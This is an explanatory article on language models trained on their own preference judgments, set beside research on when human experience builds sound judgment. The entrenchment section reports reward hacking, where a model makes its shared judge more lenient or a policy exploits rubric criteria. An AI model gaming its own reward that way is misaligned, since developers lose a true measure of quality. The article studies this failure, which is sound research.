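# When Self-Generated Practice Improves a Language Model's Judgment and When It Entrenches Errors

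## How a language model trains on its own judgments

In self-generated preference training, a language model learns from comparisons it makes between its own answers. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities that its parameters determine. Developers first fit those parameters to a very large body of text, then adjust them to make the model's answers more useful. In this second stage, people usually compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model towards the kind that people preferred. Self-generated preference training uses the model's own comparisons instead.

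Human comparisons are expensive and slow to collect. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) also argue in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that a model trained on human preferences may never exceed the level of the people who supplied them. Developers of large models have since adopted related methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a network that both writes answers and grades them on tasks that are hard to verify, with only a small set of human annotations. Moonshot AI reports that its Kimi K2 model similarly acts as its own critic on such tasks.

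Practice on its own verdicts may improve a model's judgment if those verdicts are right often enough. But if they have the same faults as the model's writing, practice may lead the model to repeat those faults more often and with more confidence.

The model being trained is called the policy when it produces answers. The judge is whichever model scores or compares those answers. In self-generated preference training, the same network does both, and only the instructions in its prompt differ.

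### Two senses of judgment

Good judgment can mean that a model does open-ended work well. For example, when asked how to tell an employee that a promotion has fallen through, it chooses sensible things to say and leaves out the rest. Good judgment can also mean that the model compares answers accurately, such as by ranking the better of two letters to that employee first.

Yuan and colleagues measured these abilities separately. To measure answer quality, they had GPT-4 compare answers from different versions of their model on 256 test prompts and choose the winners. To measure accuracy in comparing, they took answers that people had already ranked and counted how often the model ordered a pair the same way, which they call pairwise accuracy. Both measures rose in their experiments, but they need not rise together. Many people can recognise a good letter that they could not have written,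 and a model might write decent letters but rank them mostly by length.

Self-training relies on a model's ability to judge answers to improve its ability to produce them. If a model can pick out the better of its own attempts, training on those choices can bring its typical answer closer to its best one. If it chooses no better than chance, its choices provide no useful training signal, and if it systematically prefers the worse attempts, its typical answer gets worse.

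### One round of training

The procedure of Yuan and colleagues is the standard example of a language model training on its own judgments. They first trained a base model on 3,200 requests with answers written by people, and on 1,630 grading examples, keeping only those whose grades ranked the answers in the same order as people had. Some of the first judge's accuracy therefore comes from people. After that, the training uses the model's own judgments.

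A round begins with prompts. In the main experiments, a separate, fixed model wrote new ones imitating the human examples. Suppose one of them reads: "The father of my colleague Maria, a retired bus driver, died last week. Help me write her a short letter." The policy then answers the prompt several times (Yuan and colleagues took four answers per prompt). The answers differ because the policy draws each token at random from the probabilities it assigns.

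Next the same model receives each draft inside a different prompt, which tells it to act as a grader. The grading prompt in these experiments awarded up to five points, one on top of another: for relevance, for covering a substantial part of the request, for being useful, for being comprehensive and well organised, and for showing expert knowledge. The model wrote a short justification and then the score. Since a second reading of the same draft can produce a different score, the researchers had the model grade each answer three times and took the average. For Maria's letter, with invented scores, the result might look like this:

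| Draft | What it contains | Three scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Four plain sentences; mentions the father's years on the buses; offers to take Maria's Friday shift | 3, 4, 3 | 3.3 |
| B | Five polished paragraphs on grief, opening with a quotation | 5, 4, 5 | 4.7 |
| C | Warm but general; could go to anyone | 4, 4, 3 | 3.7 |
| D | One line: sorry for your loss | 2, 1, 2 | 1.7 |

The highest-scoring draft, B, and the lowest-scoring draft, D, form a preference pair, which is two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better, in this case B. Drafts A and C are discarded. If the highest and lowest scores had been equal, the whole prompt would have been discarded. Averaging three readings reduces the effect of random variation between them, but it doesn't remove a bias that all three share, such as a preference for polished writing.

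Yuan and colleagues gathered 3,964 pairs of winning and losing answers for their first round of self-training and updated the model on them. The updated model then wrote and graded the answers for the next round, which yielded 6,942 pairs. The judge in the second round had therefore been trained on the first judge's verdicts. In their experiments, training on pairs helped, but training on the winning answers alone did not.

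### What the update does

The update in these experiments uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised for human comparisons. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

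In this formula:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning answer (draft B) and $y_l$ the losing one (draft D).
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with its current parameters $\theta$, writes answer $y$ in response to $x$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a reference model, a frozen copy that does not change during the update.
- $\rho(y)$ is the ratio of those two probabilities. It shows how much more or less probable an answer has become since training began.
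- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the policy to the reference model. Yuan and colleagues used 0.1.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1; zero becomes one half.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all preference pairs.

The formula comes from an older objective, which is to maximize reward minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the policy's divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution, in which each answer's probability is its reference probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is its reward, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. They put this difference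 into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for the chance that one option beats another given the difference between their rewards. This gives the loss above, so developers no longer need to train a separate reward model on the comparisons.

For Maria's letter, if the reference model is a copy of the policy at the start of the round, both ratios equal 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Each step then raises the probability of draft B and lowers that of draft D. Suppose that after some training the logarithm is +10 for B and −10 for D. (For a letter of 400 tokens, +10 means that each token has become only about 2.5 per cent more probable on average.) The input to $\sigma$ is then 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the loss has fallen to about 0.13. DPO weights each pair by how badly the policy still misorders it, so this pair's weight has also dropped, from 0.5 to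 about 0.12. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting a model can degenerate. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, it can also fall while both become less probable, provided the loser falls further.

The formula ignores the size of the scores and whether the verdict was correct, and both omissions matter a good deal when the labels come from the model itself. A pair scored 4.7 and 1.7 counts exactly as much as a pair scored 3.4 and 3.3. If the judge had put D above B, the first step would have been just as large, but in the opposite direction.

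The reference model limits how far training can move the policy. If developers replace the reference each round, it limits movement within a round but not the total movement from the original model over many rounds. *G-Zero* (2026), another system that trains a model on pairs of its own answers, uses a snapshot from the start of each round as its reference.

Repeated rounds of training cause a different problem, which would arise even with a perfect judge. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed a self-rewarding model with 8 billion parameters through four rounds and had an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, score the winning and losing answers. The gap between the scores shrank ninefold. DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so when they are nearly alike, the push towards one and the push away from the other almost cancel. To preserve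 the difference, Wang and colleagues draw the losing answers from the initial model.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores every answer in a group instead of forming pairs. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, then makes answers with positive results more probable and answers with negative results less probable. Maria's four drafts would get about +1.2 for B, +0.3 for C, 0 for A and −1.5 for D, so the middling drafts and the distances between scores also affect training.

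### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Neither DPO nor GRPO requires the verdicts to come from the model. For some tasks, an automatic check can supply them. For example, a developer can run a function that sorts dates on test cases to see whether its output is right. Incomplete tests may let bad code through, but their results don't depend on the policy's own judgment. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) credit exact checks like these with the large gains from reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming, but note that such checks are possible for only a small part of the work people want from language models.

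Open-ended tasks, such as writing essays, advice and condolence letters, have many acceptable answers and no mechanical check of quality. Moonshot also counts research reports as open-ended, in contrast to mathematics and competition coding. Training a model to compare answers suits these tasks better than training it to imitate a reference answer. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) chose DPO for open-ended writing because a single reference answer is rarely the only best one, though a separate reward model scored the sampled answers. Many tasks have some requirements that a program can check and others that it can't. A program can count the words in Maria's letter and confirm that it mentions her father, but it cannot establish whether the letter would comfort her.

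When a model practises on code with tests, it writes its own attempts, but the tests check them. The test results can correct the model's errors because they are an outside reference, meaning evidence of quality that does not come from the model in training. Human ratings, fixed rules and later outcomes can serve the same purpose. When a model judges its own open-ended work, the training loop contains no such evidence after the initial human examples unless someone adds it.

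### Entrenchment

Entrenchment is training that makes an error more frequent or more confident while the scores the model gives itself rise. Suppose that most bereaved people would rather receive draft A than draft B, but the judge scores B higher because its grading prompt awards a point for being comprehensive, which few people want in a condolence letter. After the update, the policy writes more letters like B. In the next round, all four drafts might open with a quotation, where only one did before, and their average score might rise from 3.3 to 4.5. The error has then become more frequent. It has also become more confident if the policy now gives such letters a much higher probability, or if the judge gives them full marks at every reading.

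The score alone cannot tell this apart from improvement. Write the average self-assigned score as $S = Q + E$, where $Q$ is the real quality of the answers on the same scale and $E$ is the amount by which the judge overrates them. From one round to the next,

$$\Delta S = \Delta Q + \Delta E.$$

The loop measures only $S$. A rise of 1.2 points could equally mean that the letters improved by 1.2 points while the judge's error stayed constant, or that they got worse by half a point while its overrating grew by 1.7. More readings by the same judge make the value of $S$ more precise but don't show how much of it comes from $Q$ and how much from $E$.

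The overrating can grow even if the judge never changes, because the policy may drift towards the kind of answer that the judge has always scored too generously. Dash and colleagues explain that a policy with a fixed outside judge can raise its score only by producing answers the judge already rates highly, but a model that shares its parameters with its judge can also do so by making the judge more lenient. This happened in their unprotected version.

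Separating the two terms requires a measurement of $Q$ from another source. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example, using a policy trained on scores from a list of explicit criteria. Strong judges using the list preferred the trained policy, but strong judges assessing the answers without the list preferred the model from before the training.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, likewise rated policies that learned to write stories with both the judge that supplied the training verdicts, in their case a separate model, and a larger reference model that took no part in the policy's training. Even a second rating can miss a fault. In one setting, the reference model gave its highest rating to a stage of the policy at which 94 per cent of the stories began with the same line. It compared stories two at a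 time, which makes a repeated opening hard to notice.

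## When people learn good judgment from experience

Psychologists asked when experience improves judgment long before anyone trained a language model, and arguments about self-generated practice now draw on their answers. Gary Klein came from a research tradition that admired the skill of experienced professionals, while Daniel Kahneman came from one that kept finding that simple formulas could beat them. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein set out to explain how both traditions could be right.

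### Two traditions

Klein's tradition, naturalistic decision making, studies skilled people at work. In the 1980s, Klein and two colleagues studied commanders at fires, expecting them to choose between two options. Usually the commanders thought of only one. They recognised the situation as similar to others they had met, imagined carrying out the action that came to mind, and changed or dropped it if they foresaw a problem. Later research found that nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how, but in detailed interviews about particular cases they described a range of cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

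Kahneman's tradition, heuristics and biases, looks for systematic errors. It goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts by simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every case. Kahneman had encountered the same problem in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training as a young psychologist. He felt he understood the candidates and could predict their performance. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident about the next candidate. He called this confidence the illusion of validity.

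Some of the disagreement came from different standards. Klein's colleagues usually identify experts by their reputation among peers, while Kahneman's compare professionals with the best available formula. An experienced clinician could easily do better than a novice but worse than the formula, and so meet only the first standard. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, require performance that is both superior and reproducible, which is stricter than requiring a good reputation.

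### Valid cues and the chance to learn them

Kahneman and Klein agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings to mind stored knowledge that contains the answer. People can therefore develop it only if the environment contains valid cues and they have an adequate opportunity to learn them, which means prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

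Kahneman and Klein say an environment has high validity if it has stable relationships between cues that someone could in principle identify and the events that follow. A building that is about to collapse in a fire very probably gives early signs of it. A share that is about to rise probably gives no public sign, because buyers would already have acted on it and raised the price. High validity does not require certainty. Poker players often lose with good bets, but good bets still win more often over many hands, so there is something to learn.

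People without skill also have intuitions, and these feel no different from skilled ones. Kahneman and Klein note that confidence often depends on how consistent the information a person has is, regardless of its quality. Several pieces of weak evidence that repeat one another can therefore make someone very confident. Kahneman and Klein recommend deciding whether to trust a judgment by looking at the environment and the person's history of learning in it.

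Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had earlier argued that researchers disagreed about experts partly because they studied different occupations. Decision researchers had mostly looked at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and cognitive scientists at people in static fields such as physics. Kahneman and Klein report how he sorted the occupations:

| Mostly good performance | Mostly poor performance | Good at some tasks, poor at others |
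|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, chess masters, test pilots, accountants, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Shanteau found that experts did better where outcomes were predictable, experience was plentiful, feedback was good and the things they judged did not change. These conditions tend to occur together (grain inspection has all of them and intelligence analysis has few), so comparing occupations cannot show how much each condition contributes to good judgment.

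Kahneman and Klein suspect that professionals are normally expert at some of their tasks and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. An auditor, for example, may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much less skilled at spotting fraud. Fractionated expertise encourages overconfidence, because success at one task leads professionals, and the people who watch them, to trust their judgment on related tasks where they have had little chance to learn.

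### Kind and wicked environments

Some environments give plenty of feedback but still teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called these wicked learning environments in 2001. His example was a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was known for diagnosing typhoid at an early stage. The physician felt patients' tongues before making his prediction, and the patients then developed typhoid because he was spreading it with his unwashed hands. Each new case strengthened his belief in his method. Kind learning environments give accurate, plentiful feedback that connects outcomes to the judgments that led to them.

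Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, restated the distinction as a comparison between the setting in which a person learns and the setting in which the person uses what he or she has learned. An environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error. If it differs systematically, the environment is wicked. They illustrate the possibilities with a manager who uses a test to predict how well job applicants will perform:

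| How the two settings compare | What happens to the manager | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| They match exactly | The test predicts performance perfectly | Kind |
| They match apart from random error | The test predicts performance imperfectly | Kind |
| Learning leaves out some cases | The firm rejects low scorers, so the manager never sees how they would have performed | Wicked |
| Learning includes cases that no longer occur | The best candidates have stopped applying, and the manager has not noticed | Wicked |
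| The settings overlap in part | The people hired get excellent mentors, who raise their performance | Wicked |
| The settings have nothing in common | The manager goes by appearance, which has no relation to performance | Wicked |

More experience reduces the effect of random error but may not correct a systematic mismatch. A manager who has seen a thousand successful hires knows no more about the people the firm turned away than one who has seen ten.

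A kind environment also doesn't guarantee skill. Waters and Gobet give roulette as an example in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*. A gambler learns the result of each spin immediately and accurately, and can practise indefinitely. But nothing the gambler can see predicts where the ball will land on a balanced wheel, so there is nothing to learn. Many gamblers think they see patterns anyway. Waters and Gobet therefore treat the regularity of the task and the quality of the feedback separately. A person can improve the feedback, for example by keeping better records, but cannot make the wheel predictable.

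### The lens model

Psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model gives these ideas a mathematical form. One side of the lens represents the task and the other represents the person's judgment, and understanding a judgment requires studying both (Brunswik Society, 2025). The cues lie between them. A weather forecaster, for instance, might use humidity, air pressure and wind as cues to predict tomorrow's rainfall.

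Researchers fit two linear regressions to a set of such cases. The first predicts the actual rainfall from the cues, and the second predicts the forecaster's judgment from the same cues. The following equation then gives the accuracy of the judgments:

$$r = G \cdot R_e \cdot R_s + C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r$ is achievement, the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- $R_e$ is the predictability of the environment, or how closely a weighted sum of the cues can follow the outcomes.
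- $R_s$ is the person's consistency, or how closely a weighted sum of the cues can follow the judgments. A person who reacts differently to the same cues on different days has a low $R_s$.
- $G$ is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is high if the person weights the cues in much the same way as the environment does.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is above zero if, say, the forecaster makes good use of a cue that the researchers left out.

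The equation has two terms because each regression splits its variable into a part that the cues predict and a leftover. Because both regressions use the same cues, the predicted part of each is uncorrelated with the leftover of the other, so only the correlation between the predicted parts and the correlation between the leftovers remain. When both variables have a variance of 1, the standard deviations of the predicted parts are $R_e$ and $R_s$, and those of the leftovers are the two square roots in the equation.

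Suppose a forecaster has matching $G = 0.9$ and consistency $R_s = 0.9$, with $C = 0$. In an environment with $R_e = 0.95$, achievement is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.77. If $R_e$ is 0.6, the same forecaster achieves only 0.49, and perfect matching and consistency would raise that only to 0.6. Practice and feedback can improve $G$ and $R_s$, but going beyond 0.6 would take new cues or a better way of combining the old ones.

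*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected results from 259 task environments in 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgments. Mean achievement was 0.55, and the means for matching, consistency and predictability were 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79. (The 2008 version, under the same title, covers 249 environments from 86 papers and also describes average achievement as fairly high.) A person at these averages therefore has some skill at weighting cues, but loses accuracy through imperfect matching, inconsistency and the limited predictability of the task.

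The loss from inconsistency is the easiest to recover. A regression fitted to a person's judgments applies that person's own weights the same way every time. Karelaia and Hogarth estimate that replacing people with such regressions would raise mean achievement from 0.55 to 0.64. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested the idea in 1970 with 29 clinicians, who used personality test profiles to distinguish psychotic from neurotic patients. Kahneman and Klein report that the models of the clinicians were almost always more accurate on new cases than the clinicians themselves. However, the models kept each clinician's mistaken weights and removed only the inconsistency.

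### Does low validity prevent learning?

Experienced forecasters get very different results in weather and politics. Murphy and Winkler reported in 1977 that when American forecasters gave a probability of rain, it rained about as often as they had said. But Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters do better with routine temperature and rain than with hail. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of political and economic forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and published the results in 2005. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, the experts' long-term political forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

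Kahneman and Klein blame poor long-term political forecasts on the environment, because large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead. Waters and Gobet add that political forecasters get few trials to learn from. A weather forecaster makes hundreds of predictions a year and can check each one the next day. The contrast between political and weather forecasters therefore reflects how much feedback they get and how quickly they get it, as well as how predictable the events are.

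The lens model studies can separate these effects, and they suggest a more limited role for validity. Karelaia and Hogarth found almost no correlation between the predictability of an environment and either matching (−0.01) or consistency (0.08), so people weighted the cues about as well in noisy tasks as in predictable ones. Low validity reduced their achievement mainly by capping it, as in the example with $R_e = 0.6$. Most of these tasks took place in laboratories, often with only two or three cues. In field studies, all of which had more than three cues, people were more consistent where the environment was more predictable (a correlation of 0.52).

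People also have trouble finding weak cues and using them consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, in which mechanical prediction beat clinical judgment in 63 studies, roughly tied in 65 and lost in 8. They argue that the available cues predicted outcomes poorly in most of these tasks, and that the formulas were often wrong too, though less often than the clinicians. They expect people to find simple, strong cues when they have enough experience and get quick feedback that isn't misleading.

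### Delay

John Sterman, a management researcher at MIT, ran two experiments on decisions whose effects arrive late. In one, which he described in the working paper *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) and published in 1989, teams of four played a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a beer supply chain. Each player ordered from the next one up, and new stock usually took three or four weeks to arrive. Customers bought four cases a week until the fifth week, and eight a week from then on. The players paid for holding stock and paid more for running out of it.

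Customer demand did not change again, but orders swung widely, peaking at an average of 32 cases a week at the factories. In the eleven games with reliable records (44 players), teams spent on average ten times what they would have spent by following a simple ordering rule with the same information. Statistical models of the players' decisions showed that they kept ordering more because, on average, they took into account only about a third of the beer they had already ordered but not yet received.

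Most players also misunderstood what had caused the swings. When Sterman asked them afterwards to sketch customer demand, the majority drew a curve that rose steeply and then collapsed. Few suggested that their own decisions were responsible. They thought they could improve by forecasting demand better, but better forecasts would have done little to help players who ignored the beer they had ordered but not yet received.

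*Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) describes an earlier experiment in which 49 people, including economists and company presidents, each managed investment in a simulated economy. They worked alone, with every variable on the screen and no time limit. The score measured the average gap between demand and capacity, so lower was better. The best possible score was 19. The best player scored 78, and the mean was 591, which is 31 times the best possible score (about 23 times without one extreme case).

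Each person played only once, so these experiments are better evidence of how badly people control a system with delays than of how well they learn to control it. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, people repeatedly managed a new product in a simulated market. Their average results improved with repetition, but experience did not reduce the harm from strong feedback effects, such as word of mouth, in which sales lead to more sales.

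The length of a delay does not seem to be the main difficulty. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) varied how long people's actions took to affect a simulated system and how strongly they affected it. Stronger effects made performance worse, but he could not show any effect of longer delays. A delay may hurt learning most when a person's own actions change the situation in the meantime, because it is then hard to tell which action produced which result. A weather forecaster who waits a week to check a forecast does not have this problem, because forecasts do not change the weather.

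### Selective and ambiguous feedback

Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth showed in 1978 how people can become confident in a worthless judgment even when they pay close attention to results. They summarise the argument in a review of decision research (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981). People usually act only on their positive judgments, so they rarely find out whether their negative ones were right. An employer learns how the hired applicants turned out but seldom learns anything about the rejected ones.

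Suppose that 60 of every 100 applicants would do well in a job, and that a manager hires 20 of them by a method no better than drawing lots. About 12 of the 20 will do well. If the firm also trains its new staff, and this raises their success rate to 80 per cent, about 16 will. The manager sees four out of five hires succeed, but doesn't see that about 48 of the 80 rejected applicants would have done well even without training. The high success rate comes from the quality of the applicants and the training, not from the manager's judgment.

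Einhorn and Hogarth also describe a waiter in a busy restaurant who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well, and gives them better service. If better service brings bigger tips, the tips will confirm his predictions even if he can't tell the customers apart. More evenings at work will only make him more confident. He could test himself by giving good service to some customers he expects to tip badly and poor service to some he expects to tip well. But if his predictions are good, the test will cost him money, so a person may understand the problem and still prefer not to run the test.

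A related problem is the hot stove effect, which Hogarth and colleagues illustrate with managers who abandon a new process after a bad start. Because the managers never try it again, they get no evidence that could correct their first impression. The waiter, by contrast, does get evidence, but it misleads him because his own actions shape it.

Feedback can also be complete and accurate but too ambiguous to show what went wrong. An outcome depends on several cues and on chance, so a good judgment may turn out badly. Karelaia and Hogarth compared performance at the start and end of training in 163 environments, with an average of about 100 practice judgments. Achievement rose by 0.18, or 44 per cent of its starting level. Telling people the outcomes explained none of this gain after the analysis controlled for their starting level and other features of the task. Telling them how the cues related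 to the outcomes did improve their matching and consistency.

Studies of more complicated tasks found similar results. In *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, people managed simulated software projects. Those who received cognitive feedback did better than those who received guidance beforehand, and best overall. Cognitive feedback covers how people make their decisions as well as the results. The neonatal nurses' cues were also useful to people who had not worked them out themselves. After confirming the cues at a second hospital, researchers used them to build a training programme for new nurses.

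### Clinicians and experience

Psychotherapy combines several of these difficulties. Waters and Gobet note that therapists get fast and continuous feedback during a session from seeing how a patient responds to a remark. They seldom find out whether the patient is better two years later, and they never see how the same patient would have fared with a different treatment. Experience should therefore improve their skill in conducting sessions more than their skill in predicting or improving long-term results.

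In *Do Psychotherapists Improve with Time and Experience?* (2016), Simon Goldberg and colleagues analyzed records of 170 therapists and 6,591 patients, covering an average of nearly five years per therapist. On average, patients improved very slightly less as therapists gained experience. However, fewer patients left treatment early, and some therapists did get better. The decline was too small to suggest that practice does harm, but the therapists as a group had learned little from experience that helped their patients recover.

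Studies of accuracy show a similar pattern. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* reports a mean achievement, its measure of accuracy, of 0.42 across 29 studies, with a low of 0.22 in psychology. Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts applied their own weightings more consistently than novices but were no more accurate overall. A clinician can become more consistent in applying a set of weights without the weights becoming more correct. These comparisons do not follow the same people over time, and the experts tended to face less predictable tasks, which the analysis could adjust for only roughly.

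### Whether ill-structured work has to be wicked

Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an essay on a site about business expertise, argues that people can learn good judgment in some fields without fixed rules. A domain is ill-structured if the same concept takes very different forms from case to case, as "competitive advantage" does in business. Whether a learning environment is kind or wicked depends on the feedback. The essay quotes Hogarth's example of emergency physicians, who work in a field with real cues to disease but rarely see what becomes of their patients. If the hospital sent them those results, their learning environment would become kinder, even though medicine would be just as varied.

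The same holds for investors who write down their reasons when they make a decision, so that they can compare those reasons with the result years later. Hogarth suggests that anyone in this position ask whether the feedback was clear, how soon it came, whether their own actions affected it, and how much was luck.

The essay offers no measurements, but Hogarth and colleagues describe experiments that support its main claim. People who often get probability problems wrong were quite accurate on the same problems when they could watch a simulation produce outcomes one after another. Better feedback still cannot create cues where there are none, and in an ill-structured field each case is less informative about the next, so a person needs more cases. The objection therefore shows that varied work does not rule out learning, but learning still requires validity.

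### People who supply their own feedback

People often practise without anyone telling them how they did. This can work if they recognise a good answer more reliably than they produce one. Kahneman and Klein describe a puzzle that asks for one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find it quickly, but almost everyone accepts "sky" on hearing it. Similarly, weaker chess grandmasters could see that a move by Bobby Fischer or Garry Kasparov was right when someone led them through it, although they would not have found it themselves.

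The ability to check an answer is of little use to people who don't use it. In a well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The price that comes to mind for the ball is 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20. Anyone can find this error with simple addition, but about half of the students at the most selective American universities answered incorrectly, as did up to 90 per cent at less selective ones.

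Confidence can serve as feedback when no answer is available. Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues studied this in *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback* (2016). Volunteers in a brain scanner judged the orientation of visual patterns that were hard to see, and said how confident they were. Nobody told them whether they were right. The researchers explained the learning that took place with a model in which the signal on each trial is

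$$\delta = c - \bar{c},$$

where $c$ is the person's confidence on that trial and $\bar{c}$ is the confidence that he or she has come to expect. When $\delta$ is positive, the model strengthens the way of reading the image that led to the answer, much as a reward would. Activity in brain areas that respond to rewards followed this signal, and it did so more strongly in the people who learned more.

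This kind of learning requires people to be more accurate when they are more confident. In a simple visual task they usually are, because a clearer impression of the pattern makes a person both surer and more likely to be right. If four out of five confident answers are correct, the learner strengthens a correct reading of the image four times as often as an incorrect one. When Kahneman assessed officer candidates, his confidence came from the coherence of his impression of each candidate, which had almost nothing to do with how the candidate later performed. Learning from that confidence would have strengthened accurate and inaccurate impressions alike.

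People can also learn wrong answers when they answer questions without being corrected. In *The Positive and Negative Consequences of Multiple-Choice Testing* (2005), Roediger and Marsh gave students multiple-choice questions and did not tell them which answers were right. The students later answered the same questions without the options and were warned not to guess. The first test helped them overall, since they answered more of these questions correctly than questions they had not seen before. But they also gave more of the wrong options as answers, especially when the first test had offered more wrong options. Butler and Roediger found in 2008 that telling students the right answers increased the benefit of such tests and reduced this harm.

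The same practice thus strengthened both correct and incorrect answers, and its overall effect depended on how many answers were correct at the start. Karelaia and Hogarth's data also include groups that improved with no feedback at all. In these groups, the product of matching and consistency ($G \times R_s$) rose by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.35 in groups that learned how the cues related to the outcomes. The groups started from different levels, so comparing the two figures does not fairly measure how much the extra information helped.

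In *Streetlights and Shadows* (2009), Klein warns that people who receive constant, clear outside feedback may come to depend on it and do worse when they have to work without it. In experiments Schmidt and Wulf published in 1997, people who learned a movement while a display continuously showed them how they were doing performed better than others during practice, but worse in later tests without the display. They had less need to learn to notice their own mistakes while the display was there.

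## The case that a model can teach itself to judge

Some researchers argue that language models can improve by practicing without corrections, as students can when they are already mostly right. In pretraining, the first stage of training, models learn from text that includes good and bad writing and much of what people have said about both. On this view, the model already has most of the judgment it needs, and training on its own verdicts brings that judgment into its answers.

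### Why a model might already be a good judge

Recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one, though this is less obvious for an essay than for a word puzzle. Comparing two answers should also be easier than grading each alone. In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) treat this as a widely accepted principle for both people and models, and they built their training method on it.

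Supporters also argue that pretrained models have knowledge that their ordinary answers do not use. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) say in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that models already learn concepts such as truthfulness and helpfulness in pretraining, so developers mainly need to draw them out. They cite research in which pretrained models, given enough attempts at each problem, solved at least as many problems as versions with further training. The further training seems to have made right answers more frequent without enabling the models to solve new problems.

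Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, found unused knowledge in judging too. They tested small models on RewardBench, a collection of pairs that each contain a better and a worse answer. When a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored each answer out of five, as in the method of Yuan and colleagues, it gave the better answer a higher score in only 24 per cent of cases. That is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing because the model often gave both answers the same score. The researchers then asked the model whether each answer was suitable, and calculated

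$$p = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

from the probabilities it assigned to the words "Yes" and "No". The better answer now came out ahead in 71 per cent of cases. For a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, the figure rose from 17 to 78 per cent. The written scores had lost information that the probabilities still contained. The wording of the question mattered as well. Garg and colleagues had selected separate prompts for code, mathematics, chat and safety, and when they deliberately mixed these up, a Qwen model's accuracy fell from 78 to 58 per cent.

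*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) reports a similar result for open-ended answers. Training on 160 examples was enough to make pretrained models markedly better at predicting how an outside judge would score their own answers. Since this took so few examples, the training probably brought out an ability the models already had. However, a model trained to predict a judge's scores learns what that judge prefers, which may not be what makes an answer good.

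Yuan and colleagues used one model both to follow instructions and to grade the answers, partly because they expected skill in one task to help with the other. Grading an answer involves following instructions, so a model that gets better at following instructions might also get better at grading.

### From Constitutional AI to self-rewarding models

Developers used models for feedback before they let a model judge itself throughout training. In Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a set of principles, and a language model uses them to criticise and revise answers. Feedback from the model then trains a separate reward model, which is used to train the policy with reinforcement learning. This replaced many human comparisons, but people still chose the principles, and the reward model could not improve along with the policy because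 it stayed fixed during reinforcement learning.

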